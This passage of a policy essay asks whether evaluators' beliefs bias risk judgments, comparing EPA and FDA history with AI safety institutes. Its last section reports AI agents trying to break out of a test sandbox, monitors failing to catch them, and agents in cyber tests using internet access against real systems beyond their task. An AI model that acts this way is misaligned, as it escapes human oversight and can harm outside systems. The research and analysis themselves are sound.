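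Field found some support for this. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the ideas behind the concern. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that advanced AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little.

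But familiarity is a weak test of who is right. People who find a theory unconvincing seldom learn its vocabulary, and people who are already frightened have more reason to read about it. Grace and colleagues give a similar warning about their own respondents. In Field's survey, safety researchers also knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, which is also needed to test models. Even if thinking about the subject caused the whole difference between 5% and 9% among AI researchers, it would explain only a small part of the gap between 5% and the safety leaders' 25%.

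The accuracy of believers' past forecasts would be a better test of their expertise, but the yearly surveys could also help. If recruits who arrive with different beliefs are learning from the same evidence as they work on the same models, their estimates should converge. If the worried and sceptical recruits still disagree as much after two years of shared test results, their estimates probably depend mostly on what they believed when they arrived.

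## Did staff conviction shift decisions at the Environmental Protection Agency?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long faced the accusation that critics now make against AI safety institutes, that the convictions of its staff bias their decisions. The agency, which President Nixon created in 1970, regulates pollution, pesticides, toxic chemicals and hazardous waste. Shortly before he became President Reagan's budget director in 1981, David Stockman warned fellow members of Congress about "hotshot junior lawyers and zealots ensconced in the EPA" who, he said, were draining money from American industry.

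Researchers have since studied what EPA staff believed and what the agency decided. It is hard to show that the beliefs affected the decisions, because a strict decision can also result from a law that requires it, a written policy, worried residents or the agency's leaders.

### What became of the early zealots

Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, interviewed 21 senior career officials at EPA about their work under Reagan. They recalled that the young agency had attracted a fair number of committed environmentalists, who liked the idea of a regulator that industry had not yet captured. But most of the agency's first 6,000 employees had transferred from older departments, and the culture they brought with them was not zealous. The zealots' careers stalled, and by the late 1970s most of them had left.

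Downs predicted this kind of decline in a growing agency. The decline also suggests that the process Schneider described, in which people who don't fit an organisation leave it, can remove believers as well as non-believers.

Reagan's first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, expected her staff to resist. Her aides listed officials to transfer or demote, and candidates for some posts had to say whether they were "tree huggers". Yet the senior officials mostly did as she asked. One closed the noise pollution office he ran, although he thought its work mattered. Another, whom a colleague considered something of a zealot, disliked weighing health against cost, but he wrote an analysis of the costs and benefits of limiting lead in petrol that the White House budget office showed to other agencies as a model.

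Three lower-ranking officials resisted openly. One of them, Hugh Kaufman, leaked documents to the *New York Times* and testified to Congress. The resulting investigations led Gorsuch and one of her assistant administrators to resign. A few determined people can therefore have a large effect on an agency without distorting any risk estimates. Most of the officials Golden interviewed disapproved of Kaufman and thought he had damaged EPA's reputation.

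Golden concluded that attitudes do not necessarily turn into behaviour. Her evidence is officials' own accounts of what they did, and senior civil servants have a reason to describe themselves as loyal. Some also kept quiet because they feared a transfer. More importantly, obeying orders is different from judging evidence neutrally. A scientist could follow every instruction and still lean, without noticing, towards the higher of two plausible risk estimates.

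In a survey from the same period, *How Liberal Are Bureaucrats?*, Rothman and Lichter (1983) also found less zeal than Stockman did. They questioned senior civil servants, including 102 at EPA and eight other agencies they classed as "activist", and found "scant support" for the view that the bureaucracy was hostile to business. They grouped the nine agencies together, so the result may not describe EPA's staff well.

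### Scientists' judgments vary with their employer

Surveys of scientists outside EPA give better evidence about judgments of risk. For *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, Lynn (1986) interviewed 136 specialists in workplace health who worked for companies, universities or government. When asked whether a chemical that causes cancer has a dose below which it does no harm, 80% of industry scientists said yes, compared with 61% of university scientists and 37% of government scientists.

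The three groups also disagreed about evidence from laboratory animals. If a substance had clearly caused tumours in animals, 69% of government scientists thought it should count as a cancer risk for people, compared with 52% of university scientists and 27% of industry scientists.

Their answers were linked to their politics. Among those who reported voting for one of the two main candidates in 1980, 63% of those who believed in a safe dose had chosen Reagan, compared with 30% of those who didn't. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences had found no conclusive biological support for either position, so the evidence could not settle the question.

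Lynn found that the differences between employers remained after allowing for age, sex, region, religion and family background. A single survey can't show whether scientists chose employers who shared their views or changed their views on the job. Scientists with different employers disagreed less on some questions of value. For example, 89% of those in industry supported reducing cancer risks even if it raised prices.

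Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, surveyed 170 members of the Society of Toxicology and found that those in industry thought chemicals were less harmful than those in universities and government did. They call this "affiliation bias" in a shorter version of the article. The industry toxicologists had slightly more confidence than the others in animal tests as a guide to human health, but they tended to have less confidence than the others when a test indicated that a chemical caused cancer.

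A general opinion about animal tests can't explain that reversal. The industry toxicologists seem to have set a higher standard for alarming results, much as critics say believers in AI risk set a higher standard for reassuring ones. The pattern could still be reasonable if the toxicologists knew of specific ways cancer tests mislead. The survey doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

Researchers found similar differences elsewhere. In *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, British toxicologists in industry had more favourable attitudes to chemicals than those in universities. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, a Canadian survey, linked toxicologists' technical judgments to their employer, sex and worldview. Together these surveys are good evidence that experts in different workplaces judge the same kind of risk differently. They are much weaker evidence about official decisions, because the scientists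 were answering a questionnaire, not setting a binding limit.

### How caution multiplies

To estimate how many cancers a pollutant will cause, a regulator multiplies several uncertain numbers, including how much escapes into the air, how much people breathe in, and how dangerous each unit is. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, point out that moderate caution about each number can produce an extreme result. Suppose the best estimate of a risk, the product of five numbers, is 1 in a million. An assessor who cautiously doubles each number gets 32 in a million (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32).

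The range of risk estimates can be far wider in practice. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried two plausible values for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

Caution can also make people less safe by leading an agency to address a smaller risk before a larger one. Suppose chemical A causes 2 cancers a year and chemical B causes 1. If assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10, their estimates will be 4 and 10. An agency that can deal with only one chemical will choose B and leave the more dangerous one alone.

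By the same arithmetic, a believer could have a large effect without making an obvious mistake. Raising each of five numbers by only 15% doubles the final estimate, and a reviewer who checked the numbers one at a time might accept all five.

But the EPA required much of this caution in writing. Its 1986 guidelines on cancer risk called for a "plausible upper bound", a figure that the true risk is very unlikely to exceed, rather than a best estimate. The agency usually predicted the effect of small doses with a method that assumes even a single molecule can cause cancer. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that this method often gives estimates hundreds or thousands of times higher than the alternatives.

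An EPA scientist who privately believed in a safe dose would still have had to follow the guidelines, so Lynn's survey can't be used to predict that scientist's official estimate. The agency issued the guidelines under Reagan's appointees, after a long debate in the administration and Congress, so they are hard to attribute to zealous lower-ranking staff.

The choice also had respectable defenders. A National Academies committee said in 1983 that the most cautious assumption may be appropriate when science gives no basis for choosing between alternatives. In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, Adam Finkel warned against hasty changes when EPA later began to lower some of its estimates.

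Nichols and Zeckhauser would rather have scientists report how likely each estimate is to be right and let policymakers act on the average. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the average is 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of the higher, more cautious figure. A society that especially fears cancer could then spend more to prevent it without overstating the risk. Keeping an AI evaluator's estimate of the danger separate from the threshold for a warning follows the same principle.

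The guidelines still left some choices to individuals. EPA's cancer specialists estimated the risk of benzene from studies of exposed workers. Two other EPA analysts, using the same basic model and data, argued that the estimate was four times too high, and a doctor working for industry said it was ten times too high. The specialists may have leaned towards caution, but some of the objections came from within the agency.

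William Ruckelshaus, who ran EPA in the early 1970s and again after Gorsuch, came to doubt that anyone could keep values out of risk assessment. In 1983 he told scientists that nothing would damage public confidence faster than the suspicion that policy had influenced an assessment of risk. A year later he said that separating the assessment from policy was "rather more difficult to accomplish in practice".

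### Who made the Superfund clean-ups so strict?

Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites, provides some of the strongest evidence that EPA has been too cautious. *How costly is "clean"?* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1999) examined 150 sites and estimated that, at most of them, the clean-up would prevent less than a tenth of one case of cancer and cost more than $100 million per case prevented.

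In a second article, *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (1999), Viscusi and Hamilton examined what drove decisions at 130 sites. They found that the risk level regulators aimed for depended largely on political factors and on common errors in judging risk, such as anchoring (staying too close to the first number one hears) and the availability heuristic (judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind). The regulators also did not distinguish between risks to people already living near a site and risks to people who might live there one day.

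Neither article measured what the regulators believed about pollution. Anchoring affects people with no interest in the environment, and political influence on a clean-up comes at least partly from outside the agency. The law also played a part. Hamilton and Viscusi explain that Congress told EPA in 1986 to seek permanent solutions that met strict standards. The agency then chose cautious assumptions of its own, but these were policy for the whole programme rather than the habit of a few believers.

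Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper studied decisions at more than 100 Superfund sites and found that EPA took cost into account. The agency preferred burning contaminated soil to sealing it in place, and at larger sites it seemed willing to pay up to $40 million more to do so. Someone who cared only about removing all contamination would presumably have been less sensitive to cost. The preference for permanent solutions matched what Congress had asked for.

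None of these studies compared the clean-ups chosen by officials who worried more about chemicals with those chosen by officials who worried less. To find the effect of conviction, a researcher would need to know the views of the officials responsible for each site. If the more worried officials chose stricter clean-ups at similar sites under the same law, belief would be a likely cause.

### Enforcement under Reagan's appointees

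A change of leadership provides a better test. The Reagan administration tried to weaken environmental regulation mainly by changing how the EPA was run, and passed up chances to change the laws. If enforcement weakened as the new leaders wanted, staff conviction probably had little effect, but if it held up, something other than the leadership must have sustained it.

Wood (1988), in *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements*, tracked how vigorously the EPA enforced the air pollution laws from 1977 to 1985. Wood concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency with substantial resources and "a zeal for their use". Such an agency could even move in the opposite direction from what its superiors wanted.

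This is the most direct evidence that committed staff influenced what EPA did, and changes in the law are an unlikely explanation for it. But Wood studied enforcement figures, not staff beliefs, and Congress, the courts or ordinary routine could also have kept enforcement going. After Ruckelshaus returned to lead the agency in 1983 and told staff that he wanted active enforcement, any increase might reflect his instructions rather than their convictions.

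In Cook and Wood (1989), *Principal-Agent Models of Political Control of Bureaucracy*, Brian Cook challenged Wood's research design and statistical tests. Golden's interviews also suggest that staff did not revolt. Gorsuch reorganised the enforcement office three times in a year, and some of its lawyers had nothing to do because their files were in boxes. The lawyers told Golden that they disliked their bosses but did not sabotage their work. One said that journalists could see the fall in enforcement from the published numbers, without any leaks.

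Wood's finding is also more about effort than accuracy. A zealous inspector who brings more cases may be right in every one. Enforcement figures don't show how often inspectors accused a company that had obeyed the law.

### The argument that there is no general bias

In *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, Bagley and Revesz (2006) reject the common belief that agencies like the EPA regulate too much. They accept that most EPA employees identify strongly with the agency's mission, but they found no systematic evidence either way on whether such convictions bias an agency's decisions.

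They give several reasons to doubt that the effect is large. Officials think about promotion, professional standards and the quality of their work more often than about ideology. They need the cooperation of the companies they regulate. Political appointees have much control over what an agency produces, and can get information from industry and campaigners as well as their own staff.

EPA's record on toxic air pollutants supports this view. The Clean Air Act required the agency to keep a list of hazardous pollutants and set limits for them. In two decades it added only seven, and Congress responded in 1990 by writing a list of 189 into the law. An agency whose staff were eager to regulate would have had little reason to wait.

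EPA could still have been overcautious despite the delay. Because listing a pollutant had serious consequences for industry, EPA studied each one at length before acting. An agency can therefore be too strict with the few substances it has listed while being too lax with the many it hasn't. Anyone who looked only at the limits it set would think the agency more zealous than it is.

Bagley and Revesz also point out that outside pressure can push an agency toward more regulation or less. The public has worried greatly about nuclear power, which experts consider fairly safe, and very little about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. The EPA put relatively little effort into radon, although its risk was relatively high. Companies notice the cost of a new rule at once, while someone who gets cancer decades after exposure to a chemical will rarely connect it to a rule that an agency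 failed to make.

Much of their case is reasoning about incentives, and some of their evidence concerns other agencies. Their case is a good answer to the claim that committed staff must make an agency too strict, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that a believer will sometimes choose the more alarming of two assumptions.

### Reviewers who said their managers hid risks

More recently, some EPA staff have complained about pressure to find less danger. In 2021, four scientists who reviewed new chemicals before they went on sale said that managers had deleted hazards from their assessments or pressed them to downplay them. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a nonprofit that represents government whistleblowers, took up their case, and a fifth scientist later joined the four.

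The EPA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported in 2023 that the new chemicals programme lacked complete guidance to keep its decisions consistent and open. In September 2024 the inspector general concluded that managers had retaliated against three of the scientists after they raised scientific disagreements. The 2024 reports dealt with how managers treated the scientists and did not establish how dangerous the disputed chemicals were.

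A critic of believers could argue that the reviewers had exaggerated the hazards and that the managers were correcting them. The retaliation weakens that explanation, since a manager with a good scientific answer shouldn't need to punish anyone, but it doesn't disprove it. An independent team could test it by reassessing the same chemicals without knowing which conclusions came from the reviewers and which from the managers. The case does show that a worried scientist's opinion may never reach the final document.

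The conflict became much more public in June 2025, when hundreds of EPA employees signed a "declaration of dissent" that accused the agency's leaders of ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters. Within days, EPA put about 140 of them on leave and said it would not tolerate officials who undermined the administration's agenda. Later that summer it announced the closure of its main research office. The declaration is evidence that the signers, a small and self-selected part of the workforce, held strong convictions, but it doesn't show that those convictions had altered an assessment.

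In February 2026 the agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the basis for its limits on emissions from cars. The political leadership was able to reverse one of the most important risk judgments in EPA's history, whatever the career scientists thought. That fits Bagley and Revesz's account of who has the power, but it doesn't show how much staff beliefs influence the thousands of smaller decisions that leaders never read.

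### What carries over to AI institutes

At EPA, a scientist's opinion has to pass through laws, guidelines, managers, public comments, White House review and often a court before it costs a company anything. Advice from an AI safety institute can reach a minister with far fewer checks, although it can't ban a product by itself. So even though there is only weak evidence that staff conviction changed EPA's rules, this offers limited reassurance about the institutes' advice.

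Unlike such a letter, EPA's written caution let outsiders see that the agency had counted harmless tumours as well as dangerous ones, or assumed that someone would spend a lifetime at the most polluted spot. They could then redo the calculation with other assumptions. If an AI institute says the danger is serious but does not list the assumptions behind that judgment, outsiders cannot work out how much of the judgment reflects caution.

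AI institutes also started with different staff. EPA's early zealots worked among thousands of people from older departments, while UK AISI recruited many of its specialists from the small field of AI research. A closer parallel may be one section of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which Golden also studied. Its subject was new, and it attracted younger and more zealous lawyers than the rest of the division. When Reagan's appointees reversed the section's policies, these lawyers leaked more than their colleagues, and more of them left. Of the 18 lawyers who worked there in 1979, only two remained by 1984. The American institute could lose its believers in the same way.

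The surveys of toxicologists probably apply best to AI safety institutes, because they concern experts' judgments and not the power to regulate. When the evidence could not settle a question, such as what a tiny dose of a chemical does to people, scientists with similar training gave answers that differed by employer. Forecasts about AI systems that don't exist yet leave at least as much room for disagreement.

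## Did staff attitudes shift drug approvals at the Food and Drug Administration?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the market, and for decades critics have accused it of doing so too often. They usually attribute this to reviewers' fear of blame rather than to their beliefs. When a reviewer approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, doctors can name the victims, newspapers report on them and Congress holds hearings. Patients who die waiting for a delayed drug rarely learn that it could have saved them, so a reviewer who wants to avoid blame will ask for another study.

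Henry Miller, a doctor who led the FDA's review of genetically engineered insulin in 1982, said his team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when reviews usually took years. He said his supervisor agreed that the data were good but wouldn't sign, because of how a quick approval would look if something went wrong. When the supervisor went on holiday, Miller took the papers to the next official up, who signed them. The supervisor's opinion of the drug's safety would not have predicted his refusal to sign.

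### Blame affects staff of any belief

If approving a harmful drug and rejecting a good one do the public equal harm, the FDA should reject a drug only when it is more likely than not to be harmful. But a reviewer who expects nine times as much blame for approving a harmful drug as for rejecting a good one will reject any drug with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If 100 drugs each have a 20% chance of being harmful, that reviewer will reject them all, and the public will lose about 80 good drugs to avoid about 20 harmful ones.

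Reviewers face the same blame whether they love new medicines or distrust drug companies. If the FDA replaced all its staff with randomly chosen doctors, that pressure would remain, but any effect of self-selection would disappear. To tell the two apart, a researcher could look for cases where only the pressure or only the staff changed. The FDA's history includes rough examples of both.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter explained the agency's caution more broadly in *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argued that the FDA's power rests on its reputation with doctors, scientists, companies, patients and Congress, and that officials protect this reputation because they need it to do their work. An approval is also hard to reverse without admitting a mistake, so even an official who isn't afraid has some reason to wait for more information.

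Much of the FDA's reputation dates from Frances Kelsey's review of the sedative thalidomide, which she began soon after joining the agency in 1960. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and repeatedly asked the company for more. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and Congress strengthened the agency's powers. Her scepticism is probably the best-known example of one reviewer's attitude changing the outcome of an application. But later reviewers, whatever their temperament, also learned from the praise she received that caution could advance their careers.

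Carpenter's theory also explains why the FDA sometimes hurries. Patients can draw attention to delays, as people with AIDS did when they protested outside the agency's headquarters in 1988. In an earlier study from 2002, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthier patient groups and more press coverage. A general fear of new drugs among staff would not easily explain that difference.

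### Too strict for some diseases and too lax for others

Even if reviewers have a reason to be overcautious, the FDA's standards could still be about right. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines this by comparing the harm from approving a useless drug that has side effects with the harm from rejecting a drug that works. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. The paper calculates what this false-approval rate should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

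An earlier draft, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), gives the method in detail. It rates the severity of a disease on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death), using the formula

severity = (*D* + *YLD*) / (*D* + *N*)

*D* is the number of deaths from the disease in a year, *YLD* is the number of years people lived with disability because of it, weighted by severity, and *N* is the number of people who had it. The score is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The harm from a useless drug's side effects is 0.07 for every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo also assume that half of the drugs companies test are effective.

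For pancreatic cancer, rejecting a drug that works therefore harms each patient about ten times as much as approving a useless one. On these figures, approving a drug does less expected harm than rejecting it unless the chance that it is useless exceeds 91% (0.71 ÷ 0.78). For prostate cancer, the limit is about 42% (0.05 ÷ 0.12). Montazerhodjat and Lo then chose the size of each trial, since a larger trial gives a more reliable answer but keeps a good drug from patients for longer. The table shows some of their results.

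| Disease | Severity | Best false-approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

In the final version, Isakov and her co-authors put the best rate at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. In the draft, the best rate was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for the other five.

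The usual standard is therefore too strict for most of these diseases and too lax for a few. Reviewers driven only by fear of approving bad drugs would be too strict for all of them. Applying the same numerical standard to every disease produces this mix whatever the staff feel. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace that standard to a convention borrowed from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. The study puts a drug's harm at 0.07 and its chance of working at 50%, but a toxic cancer drug can do far more harm, and a drug that did well in early trials is more likely than not to work. All 25 diseases are major causes of early death, so the FDA would have looked less strict if the list had included a larger share of mild diseases. The study also evaluates a statistical convention rather than the FDA's actual decisions, and officials sometimes approve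 a drug whose main trial failed.

### What happens just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. In return, the agency promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. Reviewers now risked criticism for slow decisions as well as wrong ones.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's most serious warning label. The first figure is imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn, and the data were compatible with anything from 1.3 to about 28.

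FDA officials disputed some of the data. Difficult cases may also take longest to review, so drugs approved near a deadline could be riskier even if nobody rushed. In a follow-up with more data, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards.

If the link is causal, the deadlines led the agency to approve some drugs too readily, the opposite of the mistake its critics complain about. Deadlines could have this effect by giving reviewers a reason to finish, without making them more favorable toward drugs.

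### Later jobs, and a missing study

The hope of a job in industry could also make reviewers more lenient. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, then doctors at Oregon Health & Science University, used LinkedIn and other public records to trace the careers of 55 people who reviewed drugs for cancer and blood diseases between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the FDA, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies (KFF Health News, *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*). Bien and Prasad said this "raises questions as to whether regulators indefatigably act in the public interest" (quoted in Mezher, 2016, *FDA and the Public Interest*).

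They did not check whether those 15 people had been easier on drug companies than the other 40. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them. No comparable study exists for drug reviewers.

No known study connects the beliefs, politics or personality of individual FDA reviewers to the drugs they approved. Such a study would be hard to do because a team of doctors, statisticians and other specialists reviews each application, and a more senior official signs the decision. A researcher would also first have to find out what the officials believed, as with EPA's Superfund decisions. Without such a study, the claim that cautious people choose to work at the FDA and make it more cautious is a guess.

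### A critic takes charge

The convictions of the FDA's leaders are easier to study because some published their opinions before they joined the agency. In 2025 the Trump administration forced out Peter Marks, who had long run the FDA's centre for vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products. In May it gave the job to Prasad, who was known for arguing that the FDA approved too many drugs on weak evidence. He had also called for caution in giving COVID vaccines to children and objected to many of Marks's decisions, according to BioPharma Dive.

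On 1 April 2025 the FDA's career scientists concluded that the Novavax COVID vaccine was safe and effective enough to approve for everyone aged 12 and over. The same day, before Prasad was in charge, the centre's acting director and others at the agency asked for a pause, according to the FDA's *Addendum to the Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*.

On 16 May, Prasad limited the COVID vaccine to people aged 65 and over and to younger people with a condition that put them at high risk. In *Center Director Decisional Memo*, Prasad (2025) praised the review team's work but disagreed with some of its conclusions. The reviewers had pointed to a trial in 30,000 adults and judged that the balance of risks and benefits "remains favorable" (Fortune, 2025). Prasad, who had the same application, answered that COVID had become much less deadly, so even rare side effects might now outweigh the benefit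 for healthy younger people. He also distrusted studies that compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people outside a trial, because people who seek out extra doses tend to be healthier to begin with.

Those are respectable arguments, and Prasad asked for a new trial in people aged 50 to 64 to settle the question. But he also used his earlier opinions as evidence for the decision. He cited two analyses to support the claim that vaccinating low-risk people might do more harm than good. He had co-written one with Marty Makary, by then the FDA commissioner, and Tracy Beth Høeg, by then Makary's special assistant. Høeg had also co-written the other. The analyses may be right, but readers who took them as independent support would overrate the case.

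Two weeks later Prasad put the same limits on a new Moderna vaccine, in a document titled *Center Director Override Memo* (Prasad, 2025). According to BioPharma Dive, he had overruled staff on COVID vaccines three times by July. A health department spokesperson rejected that description, telling CBS News that Prasad had weighed all the evidence and that calling this overruling scientists was "a distortion of the facts" (*RFK Jr.'s FDA officials overrode career staff to limit COVID shots*).

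Marks had also overruled reviewers, but in favour of approval. In 2024 he considered Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease that destroys the muscles. In a trial of 125 boys, those who received the therapy scored only 0.65 points better than the rest on the main measure of movement, a difference that chance could easily explain, though they got up from the floor 0.64 seconds faster. The reviewers were not persuaded, but Marks called such secondary results "compelling" in *Center Director Decisional Memo* and widened the approval, including to patients who could no longer walk.

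Prasad had attacked Marks for overriding the reviewers on Elevidys. In 2025, after two teenagers who couldn't walk died of liver failure following treatment, the FDA limited the therapy to patients who can walk. The deaths make the reviewers' caution look better, though they don't show whether the therapy helps boys who can still walk.

Both leaders' decisions matched the views they were already known to hold. The reviewers were less willing than Marks to approve the gene therapy and more willing than Prasad to approve the vaccines, so neither "too cautious" nor "too lenient" describes them well. But these cases were exceptional. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, said in 2024 that career staff traditionally make 99.95% of the agency's decisions on individual products.

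### What happened after the critics left

In February 2026 Prasad went further and refused to let the agency review Moderna's new flu vaccine. He signed the refusal letter himself, according to *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence*, an opinion article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. STAT reported that a team of scientists had been ready to start work, according to a summary in KFF Health News' *Refusal To Review Moderna Flu Vaccine Application Came From FDA's Prasad* (2026). David Kaslow, who led the vaccine office, had written an internal memo arguing against the refusal.

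Two weeks later the FDA agreed to review the vaccine (Neergaard, 2026, *FDA backtracks and agrees to review Moderna mRNA flu vaccine*). By then President Trump had told Makary that he was frustrated with the agency's handling of vaccines, according to a Politico report cited in BioSpace's *Makary, Prasad Under Fire as FDA Turmoil Reaches President Trump*. Pressure from the president, the company and outside scientists apparently stopped Prasad, although Kaslow's objection had not.

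Makary resigned later that spring, and Prasad had left by mid-June. The centre soon began to reverse its positions. UniQure said it would apply for approval of its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, which the agency had resisted. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, called this "another regulatory U-turn". Days later Regenxbio announced that it would resubmit a gene therapy that the FDA had rejected. According to Gardner's *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection* (2026), the agency was working through rejections from Makary's time that seemed to contradict its earlier agreements with drug companies. In October the FDA announced a plan for more flexible reviews of drugs for rare diseases (Jensen, 2026, *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*).

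Decisions therefore became stricter under leaders who wanted more proof and looser after those leaders left. The leaders' convictions could explain this, but other things changed at the same time. The FDA lost a large part of its staff in 2025 and still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026). The head of the office that reviews gene and cell therapies also left, soon after Prasad (Gardner, *Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to step down*, 2026). The new leaders had just seen what happened to officials who annoyed the president and the drug industry, so they had reason to be flexible whatever they believed.

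Two other cases don't fit the pattern of strict leaders and open-minded staff. In August the FDA approved Replimune's treatment for melanoma, a skin cancer, after rejecting it twice. An outside panel had voted 10 to 3 that the trial results were meaningful (Carey, *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*). But the FDA's own scientists had argued against the drug (Gardner, *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, 2026), so at least some of the caution had come from staff.

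The new leaders also turned down some companies. In November the agency rejected Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy a second time and accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, 2026). Outside experts had voted against the therapy in July (Fidler, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*, 2026).

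The centre for biological products got a permanent director in September, but the agency still has no permanent commissioner. The White House withdrew a nominee in November, and Sara Brenner became the latest acting commissioner, according to Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026). These disputes all concern vaccines, gene therapies and similar products. A separate centre reviews most ordinary medicines, so the disputes can't show whether the agency's decisions became stricter overall.

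### Incentives, leaders and self-selection

Blame, reputation and deadlines best explain the FDA's lasting habits, which have continued under leaders with very different opinions. The convictions of the person in charge better explain the disputed decisions of 2024 to 2026. Marks and Prasad each read a file that career scientists had already assessed, disagreed with their conclusion and explained why in writing. There is no direct evidence for or against self-selection among ordinary reviewers.

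An AI safety institute could face similar pressure to sound alarmed, whoever works there. If UK AISI reassured ministers about a model that then helped someone attack a hospital, everyone would know the institute had made a mistake. If it warned about a harmless model, the company could release the model anyway, and few people would suffer. Even staff chosen at random might therefore lean towards warning, and a critic could easily mistake their caution for the effect of hiring believers. However, the institute's dependence on companies for access creates pressure against warning, because an AI company knows which warning cost it money, unlike patients who never hear of a delayed drug.

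The evidence about leaders applies more directly to AI institutes. Prasad had to justify his decisions under a law that defines what a company must prove, and he still disagreed with his staff about the same data. The director of an AI institute has no such legal standard to meet. One director with strong views, in either direction, could change more of the published findings than dozens of evaluators, though critics of the institutes have mostly worried about the beliefs of the staff in general. Outsiders could see the disagreement at the FDA because the agency released both the reviewers' conclusions and the director's memos, which no AI safety institute is known to do.

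## How much room an AI evaluation leaves for the evaluator's beliefs

Marks and Prasad could overrule their reviewers because a drug file leaves room for judgment. An AI evaluation does too, though more at some steps than at others. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study UK AISI published on 2 December 2026, shows many of the choices evaluators make. AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers often have a second AI model monitor an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and block anything harmful. The study tests whether this monitoring is becoming less reliable.

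### Choosing a danger and building the test

In May 2026, UK AISI predicted that oversight of AI systems would probably weaken unless someone intervened. Taylor and colleagues then measured the properties that make monitoring possible and found many of them weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Researchers who look for decline where they expect it will probably find more of it than researchers who look at random. But UK AISI published its prediction months before the results, and the results could have contradicted it.

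In one experiment, AI agents tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The most alarming figure came from the sandbox with the weakest defences, according to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The monitor could read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. Stronger defences, or a monitor that read both, would probably have made the agents look less dangerous.

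Evaluators also choose how realistic to make a test. In its cyber tests, UK AISI gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real systems, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the controls on internet access and reconsidered how it designs its tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). A test with less access may understate what an attacker could do. In this case, a fear of AI doesn't predict which design an evaluator will prefer, because someone worried about criminals would want the realistic test, while someone worried about runaway agents might want the restricted one.

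### Drawing out ability and scoring it

An evaluator also has to decide when to stop looking for what a model can do. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on the model's ability, but the model did too well for the tasks to set one. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend among earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. The conclusion may well be right, but when a test is too easy to find a model's limit, the evaluator's judgment depends more on what they already expected. A more worried evaluator could have emphasised that nobody had found the limit.

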